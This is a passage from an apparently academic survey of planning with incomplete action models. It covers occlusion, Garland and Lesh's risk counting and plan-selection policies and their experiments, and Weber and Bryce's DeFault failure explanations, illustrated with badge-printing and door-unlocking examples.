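The logic first applies circumscription to the statements about occlusion, so that a fact is occluded only where some statement requires it. It then uses the persistence formula to discard every history with an unexplained change. This order avoids the Yale shooting problem. Loading occludes "loaded", shooting a loaded gun occludes "alive", and waiting occludes nothing, so the gun cannot come unloaded during the wait. If a modeller suspects that it might, she can occlude "loaded" during the wait, which allows both the history where the gun stays loaded and the one where it comes unloaded.

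Doherty and Kvarnström provide operators so that the modeller doesn't have to write occlusion statements by hand. The operator $R$ both occludes a fact and gives it a new value, as an ordinary effect requires. The operator $X$ occludes a fact without giving it a value. To describe unlocking, the manager would use $R$ for "unlocked" and $X$ for "power", and the logic would allow the power to be either on or off after the door opens.

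Because these logics have conditional effects, occlusion can also express a doubtful precondition. The manager writes that unlocking with a badge opens the door and that unlocking without one occludes "unlocked", so the door may or may not open. Doherty and Kvarnström's main example, in which three businessmen try to board a plane, includes a similar case. One of them carries a gun, and the theory should imply that he cannot board. Another arrives drunk, which sometimes prevents boarding, so the theory should leave open whether he boards.

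Kartha and Lifschitz (1994), in *Actions with Indirect Effects*, use a release predicate to state that an action releases a fact from persistence. In the badge example, the modeller would write that unlocking releases the power. *Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* notes that, for simple actions with uncertain outcomes, release does the same job as occlusion.

Other logics make persistence a property of the fact. Facts that keep their value by default are called inertial. *An Action Language Based on Causal Explanation*, by Giunchiglia and Lifschitz, introduced the action language C, in which the modeller chooses which facts are inertial by including or omitting an axiom for each. Doherty and Kvarnström also let the modeller classify facts as persistent, dynamic or durational. A persistent fact keeps its value until something permits it to change, and a dynamic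 fact varies freely within the other constraints. A durational fact, such as the presence of noise, returns to a default value as soon as nothing is keeping it at another. Doherty and Kvarnström argue that one rule for all facts is too crude, because a mountain stays in place much longer than a ball on the ground in windy weather.

This kind of choice suits facts that change on their own, but it is too broad for expressing doubt about one action. If the manager makes "power" non-inertial because she is unsure about the lock, the power also becomes uncertain after printing, or after any other action whose description does not settle it. To express a doubt about unlocking alone, she needs a mark that names both the action and the fact. Herzig and Varzinczak, in *An assessment of actions with indeterminate and indirect effects*, argue for tying causal notions to actions for a related reason.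 They find that the main existing approaches that tie causal notions to facts fail when a domain has both uncertain and indirect effects. They propose instead a dependence relation between actions and literals, which permits an action to change a literal without forcing the change.

Occluding the power during unlocking still differs from listing it as a possible delete effect, because occlusion applies afresh each time the agent unlocks the door. If the agent unlocks the door three times and somebody restores the power whenever it fails, occlusion allows all eight patterns of power cuts. The annotation allows only two, a power cut every time or none. An agent that unlocks the door once and sees the printer still running can therefore delete the annotation permanently, but with occlusion it learns nothing about the next attempt. Occlusion therefore suits effects that vary by chance, while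 an annotation suits effects that are fixed but unknown. Occlusion also permits changes in both directions, so unlocking might switch the power on unless the manager adds a constraint.

### How much the modeller has to write

Modellers usually write a schema, such as "pick up ball $b$ in room $r$", and the planner fills in particular balls and rooms. Annotations can go on the schema or on these instances. Nguyen and colleagues put them on the schema because annotating instances would greatly increase the modeller's work. With ten balls and two rooms, the schema in the gripper example has 20 instances, so its two annotations would become 40.

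In this example, annotating the schema also represents the doubt more accurately. There is only one gripper, so if the fault is real, it affects every heavy ball. With separate annotations, the gripper could lift one heavy ball from a room but not another in some completions.

A schema is too coarse for doubts about only some of the actions it covers. Suppose the building has 30 electric locks, all covered by the schema "unlock door $d$", and the manager has traced the cables of 29. An annotation on the schema would mark all 30 as uncertain and allow only two cases, that every lock cuts the power or that none does. The manager could avoid this by defining a separate action for the remaining door.

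Doubts about different facts can also be connected. If unlocking cuts the power to the printer, it may well cut the power to the lights too. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a probabilistic network could represent such connections, but they reject it because the modeller would have to supply much more information. They treat annotations as independent, so some completions contain only one of two effects that in reality have the same cause.

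Garland and Lesh also reduce the work by giving their program an option to add some completeness statements before planning starts. If an action's description lists a precondition but mentions no effect on it, the program adds a statement that the action does not make it false. For example, printing needs power, so the program adds $DoesNotMakeFalse(print, power)$. Modellers tend to leave such statements out because the usual completeness assumption already implies them.

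Garland and Lesh consider this addition safe in most domains, and it probably is for printing and power. But it is wrong for actions that use up what they need. If the model listed paper as a precondition of printing but omitted the fact that printing can use the last sheet, the program would add a false statement and the planner would not detect the problem. A modeller could instead switch the addition off and write these statements only for actions she has checked. Garland and Lesh also suggest developing programs that learn completeness statements or help elicit them from experts.

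## Finding a plan's hidden assumptions and choosing the plan with fewer

An agent with an incomplete action model can rarely prove that its plan will work, but Garland and Lesh argue that it can still have a weaker justification for acting on the plan. The agent finds every place where a gap in the model could make the plan fail, discards the places that the modeller's completeness statements cover, and prefers whichever plan has fewer left. The chosen plan may still fail, but the agent knows which assumptions it relied on and why it chose that plan.

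Planners could already either sense missing facts about the state or find plans that work without them. For missing information about actions, the only work Garland and Lesh found was on acquiring it, mainly programs that corrected action descriptions after observing what the actions did. Their method instead reduces how much a plan depends on the missing information.

The method chooses among plans it is given. A plan selection problem is a tuple $(g, C, s_0, D, L)$, where $g$ is the goal, $C$ a set of candidate plans, $s_0$ the initial state, $D$ the given model and $L$ the set of completeness statements. The ideal answer is a plan $c$ in $C$ for which $achieves(D_{true}, s_0, g, c)$ is true, where $D_{true}$ is the true model. An agent without $D_{true}$ cannot check this, so Garland and Lesh judge a selection method by how often the plan it picks reaches the goal. They also suggest counting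 how often the method recommends not acting when every candidate would fail.

### Four kinds of risk

A risk is an identified way a plan could fail because the model is incomplete. To keep the definitions short, Garland and Lesh treat the initial state as an action $a_0$ with no preconditions, whose effects are the facts true at the start. They treat the goal as a last action whose preconditions are the goal's literals, so "a later step needs this fact" also covers facts that the goal needs.

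| Risk | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible clobbering, $PossClob(a,x)$ | Action $a$ might make $x$ false, and a later step needs $x$ before any listed effect restores it | The lock might keep the badge |
| Open precondition, $PrecOpen(a)$ | Action $a$ might have an unlisted precondition that is false when the agent tries it | The printer might need paper |
| False precondition, $PrecFalse(a,x)$ | Action $a$ has the listed precondition $x$, which will be false according to the given model | The agent prints with the power off |
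| Hypothesized effect, $HypothesizedEffect(a,x)$ | The plan works only if $a$ has the unlisted effect $x$ | Unlocking would have to switch the power on |

Possible clobberings and open preconditions occur in plans that work according to the given model, and they mark where those plans rely on the model being complete. False preconditions and hypothesized effects occur in plans that can succeed only if the model is incomplete.

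If the power is off at the start, no plan works under the given model, but an agent could still unlock the door and then try to print. Printing's precondition would be false under the model, but printing might succeed if unlocking the door also switches the power on, an effect the model doesn't list. More generally, a precondition that is false under the model may turn out to be true because an earlier action made it true through an unlisted effect, or because the action that should have made it false had an unlisted precondition that wasn't met and so never ran.

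Printing first produces the same false preconditions as unlocking first, but it cannot work because no earlier action could restore the power. Counting false preconditions therefore does not distinguish an unlikely plan from an impossible one. Hypothesized effects would distinguish them, but Garland and Lesh leave open how a planner would generate them. They think a plan with one hypothesized effect is preferable to a plan with five, but that doing nothing may be better than either, and that weighing these options would be more practical with probabilities. They suggest that when a model lacks an important effect, experts could instead supply ready-made recipes for common goals.

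The rest of the method applies to plans that do work under the given model, so only possible clobberings and open preconditions still matter.

### Working backwards through a plan

The procedure for finding risks, FindRisks, goes through the plan from the last action to the first. It keeps a list of needed literals, which begins as the goal. For each action it does the following:

1. It removes from the list the literals that the action makes true, except any that the action also needs as preconditions.
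2. For each literal $x$ still on the list, it records $PossClob(a,x)$, unless $L$ contains $DoesNotMakeFalse(a,x)$.
3. It records $PrecOpen(a)$, unless $L$ contains $CompletePreconditions(a)$.
4. It adds the action's listed preconditions to the list, because an earlier action or the initial state must supply them.

The table shows what happens with the badge and the door when the managers have written no completeness statements.

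| Plan | Action | Needed after it | Risks recorded | Needed before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print, then unlock | Unlock | badge, unlocked | $PossClob(unlock,badge)$, $PrecOpen(unlock)$ | badge |
| | Print | badge | $PrecOpen(print)$ | power |
| Unlock, then print | Print | badge, unlocked | $PossClob(print,unlocked)$, $PrecOpen(print)$ | unlocked, power |
| | Unlock | unlocked, power | $PossClob(unlock,power)$, $PrecOpen(unlock)$ | power |

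Printing the badge first has three risks and unlocking first has four. The extra risk is that unlocking might cut the power, which the agent would still need to print the badge. If the agent prints first, nothing later in the plan needs power, so it doesn't matter whether unlocking cuts it.

Garland and Lesh justify preferring the plan with three risks by comparing what the given model would have to omit for each order to fail. Printing first fails if unlocking takes the badge away, and unlocking first fails if printing locks the door again, so these omissions match. An unlisted precondition can stop either action in either order. But unlocking first also fails if unlocking cuts the power, and no single omission would make the other order fail in the same way. Printing would have to make false some fact that unlocking needs, and the model would have to omit both that effect and that precondition.

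Completeness statements remove risks from the lists. Three of them are enough to remove every risk from one of the plans:

| Statement added | Risks if printing first | Risks if unlocking first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 |
| $CompletePreconditions(print)$ | 2 | 3 |
| $CompletePreconditions(unlock)$ | 1 | 2 |
| $DoesNotMakeFalse(unlock,badge)$ | 0 | 2 |

The manager never had to find out whether unlocking cuts the power, because the plan works either way and FindRisks did not flag it as a risk. She only needs to know how an action affects the facts that the rest of the plan depends on, which may be a handful out of hundreds.

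The preference would reverse if the manager had instead written, in the last line of the table, that unlocking leaves the power on and that printing leaves the door unlocked. Unlocking first would then have no risks, and printing first would still have one, because the lock might keep the badge.

FindRisks handles preconditions less precisely. As published, it looks up only $CompletePreconditions$, so a manager's statement $DoesNotRelyOn(unlock,power)$ has no effect on its result. It also counts an action that might need any of 197 unlisted facts as one open precondition, the same as an action that might need only one.

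The procedure makes one pass through the plan and compares each action with at most every literal in the model, so it runs in $O(nm)$ time for a plan of $n$ actions and a model with $m$ literals. In the building with 200 facts, and so 400 literals, a plan of 20 actions takes at most about 8,000 lookups. Working out whether a plan can fail at all is much harder, because it means reasoning about every state the plan might pass through, and the number of these can grow exponentially with the plan's length. Garland and Lesh's approach also adds computation, because the planner must produce several candidate plans for the agent to choose from. They later replaced FindRisks with a version that works forwards, so that an agent can also apply it to actions it has already taken.

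### A plan without risks cannot fail

Garland and Lesh prove two theorems about risks, one of which concerns plans that have none. Let $D'$ be any model that contains at least the information in the given model $D$ and at most the information in the true model $D_{true}$, so that $D \subseteq D' \subseteq D_{true}$. If a plan reaches the goal under $D$ and FindRisks returns no risks for it, the plan also reaches the goal under $D'$. Since $D'$ can be the true model, the plan also reaches the goal in the world.

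The proof goes through the plan's actions in order. The first action's listed preconditions are true in the initial state, because the plan works under $D$. It has no false unlisted precondition, because that would be an open precondition, so the action runs. The second action can then fail only if the first made one of the second's preconditions false. FindRisks would have recorded this as a possible clobbering if the second action lists that precondition, and as an open precondition if it doesn't. So the second action runs too, and the same reasoning applies to each later action and then to the goal, which is treated as a last action.

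The conclusion is strong because it rests on strong premises. The given model must contain no errors, the agent must know the whole initial state, and nothing but the agent's actions may change the world. The completeness statements must also be true. If the manager has declared that the agent still has its badge after unlocking, but the lock keeps the badge, then printing first is counted as having no risks even though it fails.

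A plan can be free of risks only if the modeller has declared the preconditions of every action in it complete. The qualification problem makes this hard to do honestly. For example, having the key is not enough to start a car if the tailpipe is blocked. The declaration may be reasonable for commands in a closed piece of software. For a robot in a building, it more likely means that the modeller has listed every precondition worth worrying about, and the theorem's guarantee then covers only those preconditions.

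### Critical risks

The other theorem concerns risks that could make a plan fail. Not every risk could, because a plan may have a second way of getting what it needs. In the plan that prints a badge, unlocks the door and prints again, a power cut would stop the second printing, but under the lenient rule for failed actions the agent would still have the first badge.

Garland and Lesh capture this with the notion of a vulnerable condition, which is roughly a condition with only one source. The definition starts from the goal and works backwards:

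- A literal in the goal is vulnerable if exactly one action in the plan makes it true, or if only the initial state supplies it.
- A precondition of an action is vulnerable if the action supplies a vulnerable condition and the precondition itself has exactly one source, either an earlier action or the initial state.

An open precondition is critical if the action supplies a vulnerable condition. A possible clobbering $PossClob(a,x)$ is critical if $x$ is vulnerable and $a$ would run successfully under the given model. According to the theorem, a plan with a critical risk fails under some model $D'$ that contains $D$ and agrees with all the completeness statements. A program can find the vulnerable conditions, and then the critical risks, in a single pass through the plan.

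In the two-step plans, every risk is critical because each fact has a single source. For the three-step plan, FindRisks records six risks: an open precondition for each step, the possibility that the second printing locks the door again, and the possibility that the first printing or the unlocking cuts the power. Only two are critical. The goal "unlocked" has one source, so the plan could fail if unlocking has an unlisted precondition or if the second printing locks the door again. The badge has two sources, so the other four risks are not critical.

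| Plan | All risks | Critical risks |
|---|---|---|
| Print, then unlock | 3 | 3 |
| Unlock, then print | 4 | 4 |
| Print, unlock, print again | 6 | 2 |

So the three-step plan looks worst by one count and best by the other. Adding the extra step to printing and unlocking makes the plan succeed if the lock keeps the badge, and makes it fail only if printing somehow locks the door again. Most people would probably take the extra step.

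"Possible failure" is a weak conclusion because the theorem guarantees only that a failing model exists, however implausible. The proof for open preconditions shows how to build one. If the statements leave a fact open as a precondition of an action, a model can require the fact when it is false, or its negation when the fact is true, and the action fails in that model. For example, the agent holds a badge after printing, so a model in which the lock opens only for people without a badge is enough to make unlocking a critical risk.

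Neither theorem applies to plans that have risks but no critical ones. In *Planning in Incomplete Domains*, Robertson (2012) warns against treating such plans as safe. If two actions both supply a fact, and each might fail to do so for separate reasons, no risk concerning that fact is critical, but both actions might still fail. Robertson equates critical risks with what engineers call single-fault diagnoses, which are faults that can each explain a machine's breakdown alone.

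The match is not exact when a plan repeats an action. Suppose the printer needs paper, the action's description omits this, and there is no paper. Both printings in the three-step plan then fail, yet neither counts as a critical risk, because the badge has two sources. Garland and Lesh attach risks to individual steps of a plan, but an omission in an action's description affects every step that uses the action. The count of critical risks therefore makes repeating a step look safer than it is, and using a second printer would protect the plan better than using the same printer twice.

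### Four ways of preferring one plan to another

Garland and Lesh offer four policies for comparing two plans. They assume that a plan that works under the given model is better than one that doesn't, so the policies compare only plans that both work or both fail under that model. The last two columns show each policy's result for the two orders, before and after the manager writes the three completeness statements in the earlier table.

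| Policy | Prefers $c_1$ to $c_2$ when | No statements | Three statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| $RP_\emptyset$ | $c_1$ has no risks and $c_2$ has a critical risk | no preference | print first |
| $RP_\subset$ | the risks of $c_1$ are a proper subset of those of $c_2$ | no preference | print first |
| $RP_<$ | $c_1$ has no more risks of any type than $c_2$, and fewer of at least one | print first | print first |
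| $RP_w$ | the weighted total of risks is lower for $c_1$ | print first | print first |

The original wording of $RP_<$ requires the preferred plan to have fewer risks of each type. Taken literally, this would rank neither order above the other, since both have two open preconditions. But Garland and Lesh say that $RP_<$ ranks the plan with fewer possible clobberings higher, and the table follows that reading.

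$RP_w$ multiplies the number of risks of each type by that type's fixed weight and adds up the results. It can compare any two plans, but someone has to choose the weights, and the paper gives no method for choosing them. $RP_\subset$ needs no weights but rarely applies, because two plans with different actions or a different order usually each have risks that the other lacks.

An agent may already have a preference, typically for the shortest plan. It can let the risk policy override this preference or use the policy only to break ties. The most cautious use is to break ties with $RP_\emptyset$, which affects the choice only if the agent is otherwise indifferent between the plans and one of them cannot fail while the other can. This use is hard to object to. But an agent that uses risks only to break ties between plans of equal length will never add a step to make a plan safer.

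### Extra steps and alternative actions

To see why a longer plan may have fewer risks, suppose that the agent must fetch paper before it prints. It takes a key, opens a cupboard with it, takes out the paper and prints. Printing needs both paper and power, and the power has been on since the start. Each of the three steps before printing might cut the power, so the plan has three possible clobberings. Each of its four actions also has one open precondition, which brings the total to seven risks.

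The agent can remove the three possible clobberings by resetting the circuit breaker just before printing. The reset switches the power on if it was off, so it no longer matters what the earlier steps did to the power. The new step adds an open precondition, and it might in principle ruin the paper. The longer plan therefore has six risks: five open preconditions and one possible clobbering.

Whether $RP_w$ prefers it depends on the weights. If an open precondition has weight $w_o$ and a possible clobbering has weight $w_c$, the longer plan wins when

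$$5w_o + w_c < 4w_o + 3w_c$$

that is, when $w_c > w_o/2$. With equal weights the agent resets the breaker. If it considers open preconditions more than twice as serious, it does not. $RP_<$ expresses no preference here, since each plan has more risks of one type. Completeness statements could settle the matter. If the manager knows everything about resetting the breaker, both of the added risks disappear and all four policies can favour the longer plan, provided that the remaining statements leave it with suitable risks.

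An extra step helps less if it depends on a fact from much earlier in the plan. Garland and Lesh vary the example so that the added action needs a fact from the beginning of the plan. The actions in between might have made that fact false, so the step removes some possible clobberings but adds others.

The same counting applies to alternative actions. It favours an action whose preconditions and effects are fully described over a similar one whose description is incomplete. Garland and Lesh also construct a case in which the descriptions are equally incomplete. In one plan, two actions each produce half of the goal, and the second also needs a fact from the initial state. The first action might remove that fact, and the second might undo the half the first produced, so with the two open preconditions the plan has four risks. In the other plan, the first action only prepares for the second,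 which produces both halves at once. No fact has to stay true while another action runs, so the plan's only risks are its two open preconditions. As a rule, counting risks favours plans that use each fact soon after obtaining it.

### How the plan with fewer risks can lose

When $RP_<$ or $RP_w$ chooses the wrong plan, the reason is usually bad luck. Every risk of the chosen plan may correspond to a real omission, while none of the rejected plan's risks do.

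More surprisingly, $RP_\subset$ can choose wrongly even though it prefers a plan only if the other has all the same risks and more. Suppose that the lock keeps the badge. One candidate plan is to print and then unlock. Another adds a third step, signing the visitors' book, which neither the goal nor any other action needs. The longer plan has all three risks of the shorter one, plus the risks that signing has an unlisted precondition, makes the agent lose its badge or locks the door. $RP_\subset$ therefore prefers the shorter plan, which fails because the lock has kept the badge. But whoever looks after the visitors' book also empties the lock and hands the badge back to anyone who signs. Since the model omits that effect too, the longer plan succeeds by accident.

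Garland and Lesh answer that such accidents should be rare. A possible clobbering is much more likely to be real than to be both real and repaired by a second omission, so a plan with more possible clobberings is more likely to contain a real one that nothing repairs. This argument holds if the possible clobberings are about equally likely to be real. It fails when an agent compares a plan with one very likely clobbering to a plan with three very unlikely ones. Counting then favors the riskier plan, even without a lucky repair.

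### The experiments

Garland and Lesh modified Fast Forward (FF), a planner that Hoffmann and Nebel published in 2001, to test how much counting risks improves an agent's choice of plan. The modified FF read action descriptions in which some preconditions and effects were marked "hidden". It ignored the hidden parts when building plans, so it planned with the given model. It then ran each plan with the hidden parts included to check whether the plan would work under the true model.

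Garland and Lesh began by hiding small parts of the planning problems that came with FF. Almost every plan then failed because the problems were so tightly crafted. They decided that this did not resemble an incomplete model that people would still find usable, so they switched to artificial problems generated partly at random. They adjusted these so that between 65% and 85% of the plans that worked under the given model also worked under the true one.

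In one experiment, every problem had exactly seven actions, and the agent had to use each once but could choose their order. In the other, every plan had ten positions, and at each position the agent could choose between two actions that shared a precondition and an effect but differed in other ways. Garland and Lesh report in the follow-up paper that neither experiment used completeness statements.

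| | Order of actions | Choice of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 195,254 | 341,469 |
| Average number of risks | 49.4 | 72.0 |
| Fewest and most risks | 42 and 74 | 55 and 115 |
| Success, all plans | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| Success, half with the fewest risks | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| Success, tenth with the fewest risks | 87.6% | 85.4% |

When an agent chooses from the tenth of plans with the fewest risks instead of from all plans, the failure rate falls from 23.3% to 12.4% in one experiment and from 25.3% to 14.6% in the other. Garland and Lesh estimate that an agent can get much of this improvement by generating just two plans and taking the one with fewer risks, which raises its chance of success from roughly 75% to 80%.

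The nine tenths of plans with the fewest risks succeeded 78.9% of the time in the ordering experiment and 76.3% in the choice experiment. If the tenths are of equal size, the published figures imply that the riskiest tenth succeeded only about 57% and 60% of the time, respectively. The riskiest tenth is therefore further below the average success rate than the safest tenth is above it, so an agent gains most by avoiding the worst plans.

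The experiments show that counting possible clobberings is useful, but they don't test the completeness statements, the weights in $RP_w$ or the value of extra steps. Without completeness statements, every action in a plan has an open precondition, so each plan has exactly seven open preconditions in the ordering experiment and exactly ten in the choice experiment. Within each experiment, plans therefore differ in their number of risks only because they differ in their number of possible clobberings.

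How Garland and Lesh created the gaps also favours their method. They hid preconditions and delete effects at random, so omissions were roughly equally likely everywhere, and counting assumptions works best under that condition. A human expert's omissions are probably less even, since she might describe the printer carefully and forget everything about the wiring.

They never hid add effects, because FF cannot find a successful plan that needs an add effect missing from its model. As a result, no plan in the experiments relies on a missing add effect, and lucky repairs like the returned badge could hardly occur.

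The percentages also seem to pool plans for many different problems. Seven actions have 5,040 possible orders, so the 195,254 plans must come from at least 39 problems. Ten choices between two actions have 1,024 combinations, so the other experiment must have used at least 334 problems. A real agent chooses among plans for a single problem, and the benefit there could be smaller than the table suggests. If some problems have plans that nearly all carry few risks and nearly all work, those problems raise the success rate of the lowest tenth without helping an agent choose between plans.

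### A "tenuous" link to success

Nguyen and colleagues credit Garland and Lesh with the first work on incomplete actions and on generating robust plans for them. But they object that Garland and Lesh's measure of robustness has only "tenuous heuristic connections" with the likelihood that a plan succeeds. In an earlier version of the paper, they also object to Robertson and Bryce's 2009 planner, which searches for plans with few risks, because it uses the same measure.

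The badge example confirms them. Suppose the manager knows everything about printing but does not know whether unlocking needs a badge, keeps the badge or cuts the power. She writes the six completeness statements expressing this. FindRisks then finds two risks in each order. One is the open precondition for unlocking, which both orders share. The other is that the lock might keep the badge if she prints first, or might cut the power if she unlocks first. Each order therefore has one risk of each type, so none of the four policies ranks one order above the other.

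Yet printing first works in more cases than unlocking first. The manager's three doubts give eight completions. Printing first works in the four where the lock does not keep the badge. Unlocking first works only in the two where the lock neither needs a badge nor cuts the power. If each doubt has an even chance of being real, printing first succeeds with probability 50% and unlocking first with probability 25%. FindRisks misses the difference because it records that a precondition is open without checking which precondition it could be. Here it could only be having a badge, and an agent that prints first already has one.

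Garland and Lesh's method has two advantages that this comparison doesn't show. It needs no probabilities, which often nobody can supply. The 50% and 25% are right only if each doubt is as likely to be real as not, and the manager may have no basis for assuming that. The method also works when the modeller has written nothing about where the gaps are.

The other advantage of FindRisks is speed, since it needs only one pass through the plan, however many doubts there are. Nguyen and colleagues prove that computing the exact probability of success is #P-complete, even if all completions are equally likely. #P is a class of counting problems, and its hardest members are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Three doubts give eight completions, which take a minute to check by hand, but thirty give more than a billion.

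In the experiments, plans with fewer risks did succeed more often when omissions occurred at random across the model. The work includes no comparable test on models written by people, with the gaps that people leave. An agent could reasonably count risks to discard the worst candidates, then, where possible, compute probabilities for only the few that remain.

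## Explaining in advance how a plan could fail

Garland and Lesh's method ranks finished plans. *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains*, by Christopher Weber and Daniel Bryce, presents DeFault, a planner from 2011 that takes incompleteness into account while building the plan. DeFault reads incompleteness annotations and computes a failure explanation for each plan, which is a logical formula that is true in exactly the completions where the plan fails.

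Given the manager's three doubts about unlocking the door, the plan that prints the badge first fails if the lock keeps the badge, and the plan that unlocks the door first fails if the lock needs a badge or cuts the power. The second plan's failure formula is true in more completions, so DeFault can rank the two plans, which all four of Garland and Lesh's policies leave tied.

### Planning for the best case

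A planner that simulates an annotated action must decide which possible effects to include. DeFault simulates the most favourable completion, in which no possible precondition is real, every possible add effect happens and no possible delete effect does. If no plan reaches the goal in that completion, none reaches it in any other. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020), which reuses Weber and Bryce's main example, describes this favourable assumption as the usual one in planning with incomplete models.

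Suppose the power is off at the start and the manager has marked "power" as a possible add effect of unlocking. DeFault can then propose unlocking the door and printing, and its failure explanation includes the possibility that unlocking does not switch the power on. Garland and Lesh left open how a planner would come up with such hypothesized effects, but here the modeller supplies them. Weber (2012), in *Planning, Acting, and Learning in Incomplete Domains*, defends this optimism by arguing that a plan that may work is better than no plan.

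Robertson illustrates the alternative with a printer component whose manufacturer did not specify whether A4 paper jams it. If a planner assumes a jam, it will probably conclude that no plan exists, even though the component may be fine. Assuming no jam ignores the danger. DeFault assumes that the component stays clear but records that this depends on A4 paper not jamming it.

### Building the formulas

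DeFault keeps a formula $d(x_t)$ for each fact $x$ at each step $t$, describing the completions in which the plan fails to make $x$ true. It also keeps a formula $d(a_t)$ for each action $a$ at step $t$, describing the completions in which $a$ fails. $\bot$ means "in no completion" and $\top$ means "in every completion". At the start, facts that are true have the formula $\bot$, and all others have $\top$.

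Each annotation also has a symbol of its own. For example, $\widetilde{pre}(a,x)$ is true in the completions where $x$ really is a precondition of $a$. The rule for actions is

$$d(a_t)=d(a_{t-1})\vee\bigvee_{x\in Pre(a_t)}d(x_t)\vee\bigvee_{x\in\widetilde{Pre}(a_t)}\big(d(x_t)\wedge\widetilde{pre}(a_t,x)\big)$$

An action fails if the action before it failed, if a known precondition is false, or if a possible precondition is both real and false. For the action at the start of the plan, the term for the previous action is $\bot$. The rule for facts has five cases:

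$$d(x_{t+1})=\begin{cases}d(x_t)\wedge d(a_t) & \text{if } x\in Add(a_t)\\ d(x_t)\wedge\big(d(a_t)\vee\neg\widetilde{add}(a_t,x)\big) & \text{if } x\in\widetilde{Add}(a_t)\\ \top & \text{if } x\in Del(a_t)\\ d(x_t)\vee\widetilde{del}(a_t,x) & \text{if } x\in\widetilde{Del}(a_t)\\ d(x_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If an action adds a fact, the fact is missing afterwards only if it was missing before and the action failed. If the add effect is only possible, the fact is also missing when it was missing before and the effect is not real. A known delete effect makes the fact false in every completion. After a possible delete effect, the fact is missing if it was missing before or the effect is real. The formula for any other fact does not change.

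The plan fails if its last action fails or if a goal fact is missing at the end, so DeFault joins the formulas for these conditions with "or".

### A plan with three actions

Weber and Bryce work through an example with four facts, $p$, $q$, $r$ and $g$. At the start $p$ and $q$ are true, and the goal is $g$. The plan is to take actions A, B and C in that order. The action descriptions leave five questions open, labeled $f_1$ to $f_5$ in the table.

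| Action | Known | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | needs $p$ and $q$ | needs $r$ ($f_1$), deletes $p$ ($f_2$), adds $r$ ($f_3$) |
| B | needs $p$, adds $r$, deletes $p$ | deletes $q$ ($f_4$) |
| C | needs $r$, adds $g$ | needs $q$ ($f_5$) |

Applying the two rules step by step gives the following formulas. The columns for the facts show the formulas after each action.

| Step | Action fails if | $p$ missing if | $q$ missing if | $r$ missing if | $g$ missing if |
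|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | $\bot$ | $\bot$ | $\top$ | $\top$ |
| A | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $\bot$ | $f_1\vee\neg f_3$ | $\top$ |
| B | $f_1\vee f_2$ | $\top$ | $f_4$ | $f_1\vee(f_2\wedge\neg f_3)$ | $\top$ |
| C | $f_1\vee f_2\vee(f_4\wedge f_5)$ | $\top$ | $f_4$ | $f_1\vee(f_2\wedge\neg f_3)$ | $f_1\vee f_2\vee(f_4\wedge f_5)$ |

Since $r$ is false at the start, A fails if it needs $r$. B fails if A failed or if A deleted $p$. C also fails if it needs $q$ and B has deleted it. The failure explanation for the whole plan is therefore

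$$f_1\vee f_2\vee(f_4\wedge f_5)$$

Five open questions give 32 completions. The plan succeeds only if $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both false and $f_4$ and $f_5$ are not both true. Six completions meet these conditions, so the plan fails in the other 26.

The result does not depend on whether A adds $r$, because B adds $r$ anyway. An agent that can consult an expert therefore has no reason to ask about it for this plan. Weber uses failure explanations in this way to choose which questions to ask.

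A is unnecessary. B needs only $p$, which is true from the start, so B and C can reach the goal on their own. That shorter plan fails only if $f_4$ and $f_5$ are both true, as they are in 8 of the 32 completions.

The count of 26 also depends on the rule for failed actions. DeFault uses the strict rule, under which one failed action makes the whole plan fail. The formula for each action therefore includes the formula for the previous one, so that DeFault can read every earlier failure from the end of the plan. Under the lenient rule, the same plan fails in 10 completions. If A needs $r$, for example, A does nothing, and B and C can still reach the goal.

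The strict rule also reduces the value of backup steps. With the manager's three doubts, a plan to print a badge, unlock the door and print again fails in four of the eight completions, the same number as without the second printing. Under the lenient rule, the plan fails only in the two completions where the lock both keeps the badge and cuts the power.

### Faults that matter only together

In the three-action plan, B might delete $q$ and C might need $q$, but these possibilities cause a failure only when both are true. A list of faults that can each defeat the plan alone therefore contains only $f_1$ and $f_2$. Someone who had ruled out those two would consider the plan safe, though it still fails in two of the remaining eight completions.

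FindRisks does slightly better, but it misses the connection between B and C. It records that C might have an unlisted precondition, but it records nothing about B deleting $q$, because no later action lists $q$ as a precondition. The risk for C therefore counts as much as the risk for A, although A fails whenever its possible precondition is real, while C fails only if B has also deleted $q$.

The reasoning about combinations comes from research on diagnosing faulty machines, where engineers look for sets of broken components that would explain a malfunction. Robertson treats the plan as the machine and its doubtful preconditions and effects as the components. There are four ways to prove that the plan works, since $r$ can come from A or B, and C succeeds if either $q$ survives or C does not need it. He discards two of these proofs because each assumes everything that another proof assumes,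 and also that A adds $r$.

One of the two remaining proofs assumes that $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_4$ are false, and the other assumes that $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_5$ are false. The plan fails when both proofs have a wrong assumption, which happens if $f_1$ is true, if $f_2$ is true, or if $f_4$ and $f_5$ are both true.

### Counting completions or counting sets of faults

To choose between plans, DeFault has to compare their formulas, most directly by counting the completions in which each formula is true. It can do this with an ordered binary decision diagram, a chart that branches on the open questions in a fixed order and merges branches that continue in the same way. For the three-action plan, the chart might branch on $f_1$ first. If $f_1$ is true, the plan fails in all 16 completions on that branch. If $f_1$ is false and $f_2$ is true, it fails in another 8. If both are false, it fails in the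 2 where $f_4$ and $f_5$ are true, for a total of 26.

Counting is fast once the chart exists, but the chart can grow exponentially with the number of questions. DeFault can instead count prime implicants. A prime implicant here is a minimal set of faults that together guarantee failure. The three-action plan has three: $f_1$ alone, $f_2$ alone, and $f_4$ with $f_5$. A missing add effect can also be a fault, as when the agent relies on unlocking to switch the power on.

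The number of sets alone is a poor guide to how many completions fail. Robertson compares $f_1\vee f_2$ with $f_1\vee(f_4\wedge f_5)$. Both have two prime implicants, but with five open questions the first covers 24 failing completions and the second covers 20. DeFault therefore compares the number of single faults first. If those numbers are equal, it compares the number of pairs, then triples, and so on.

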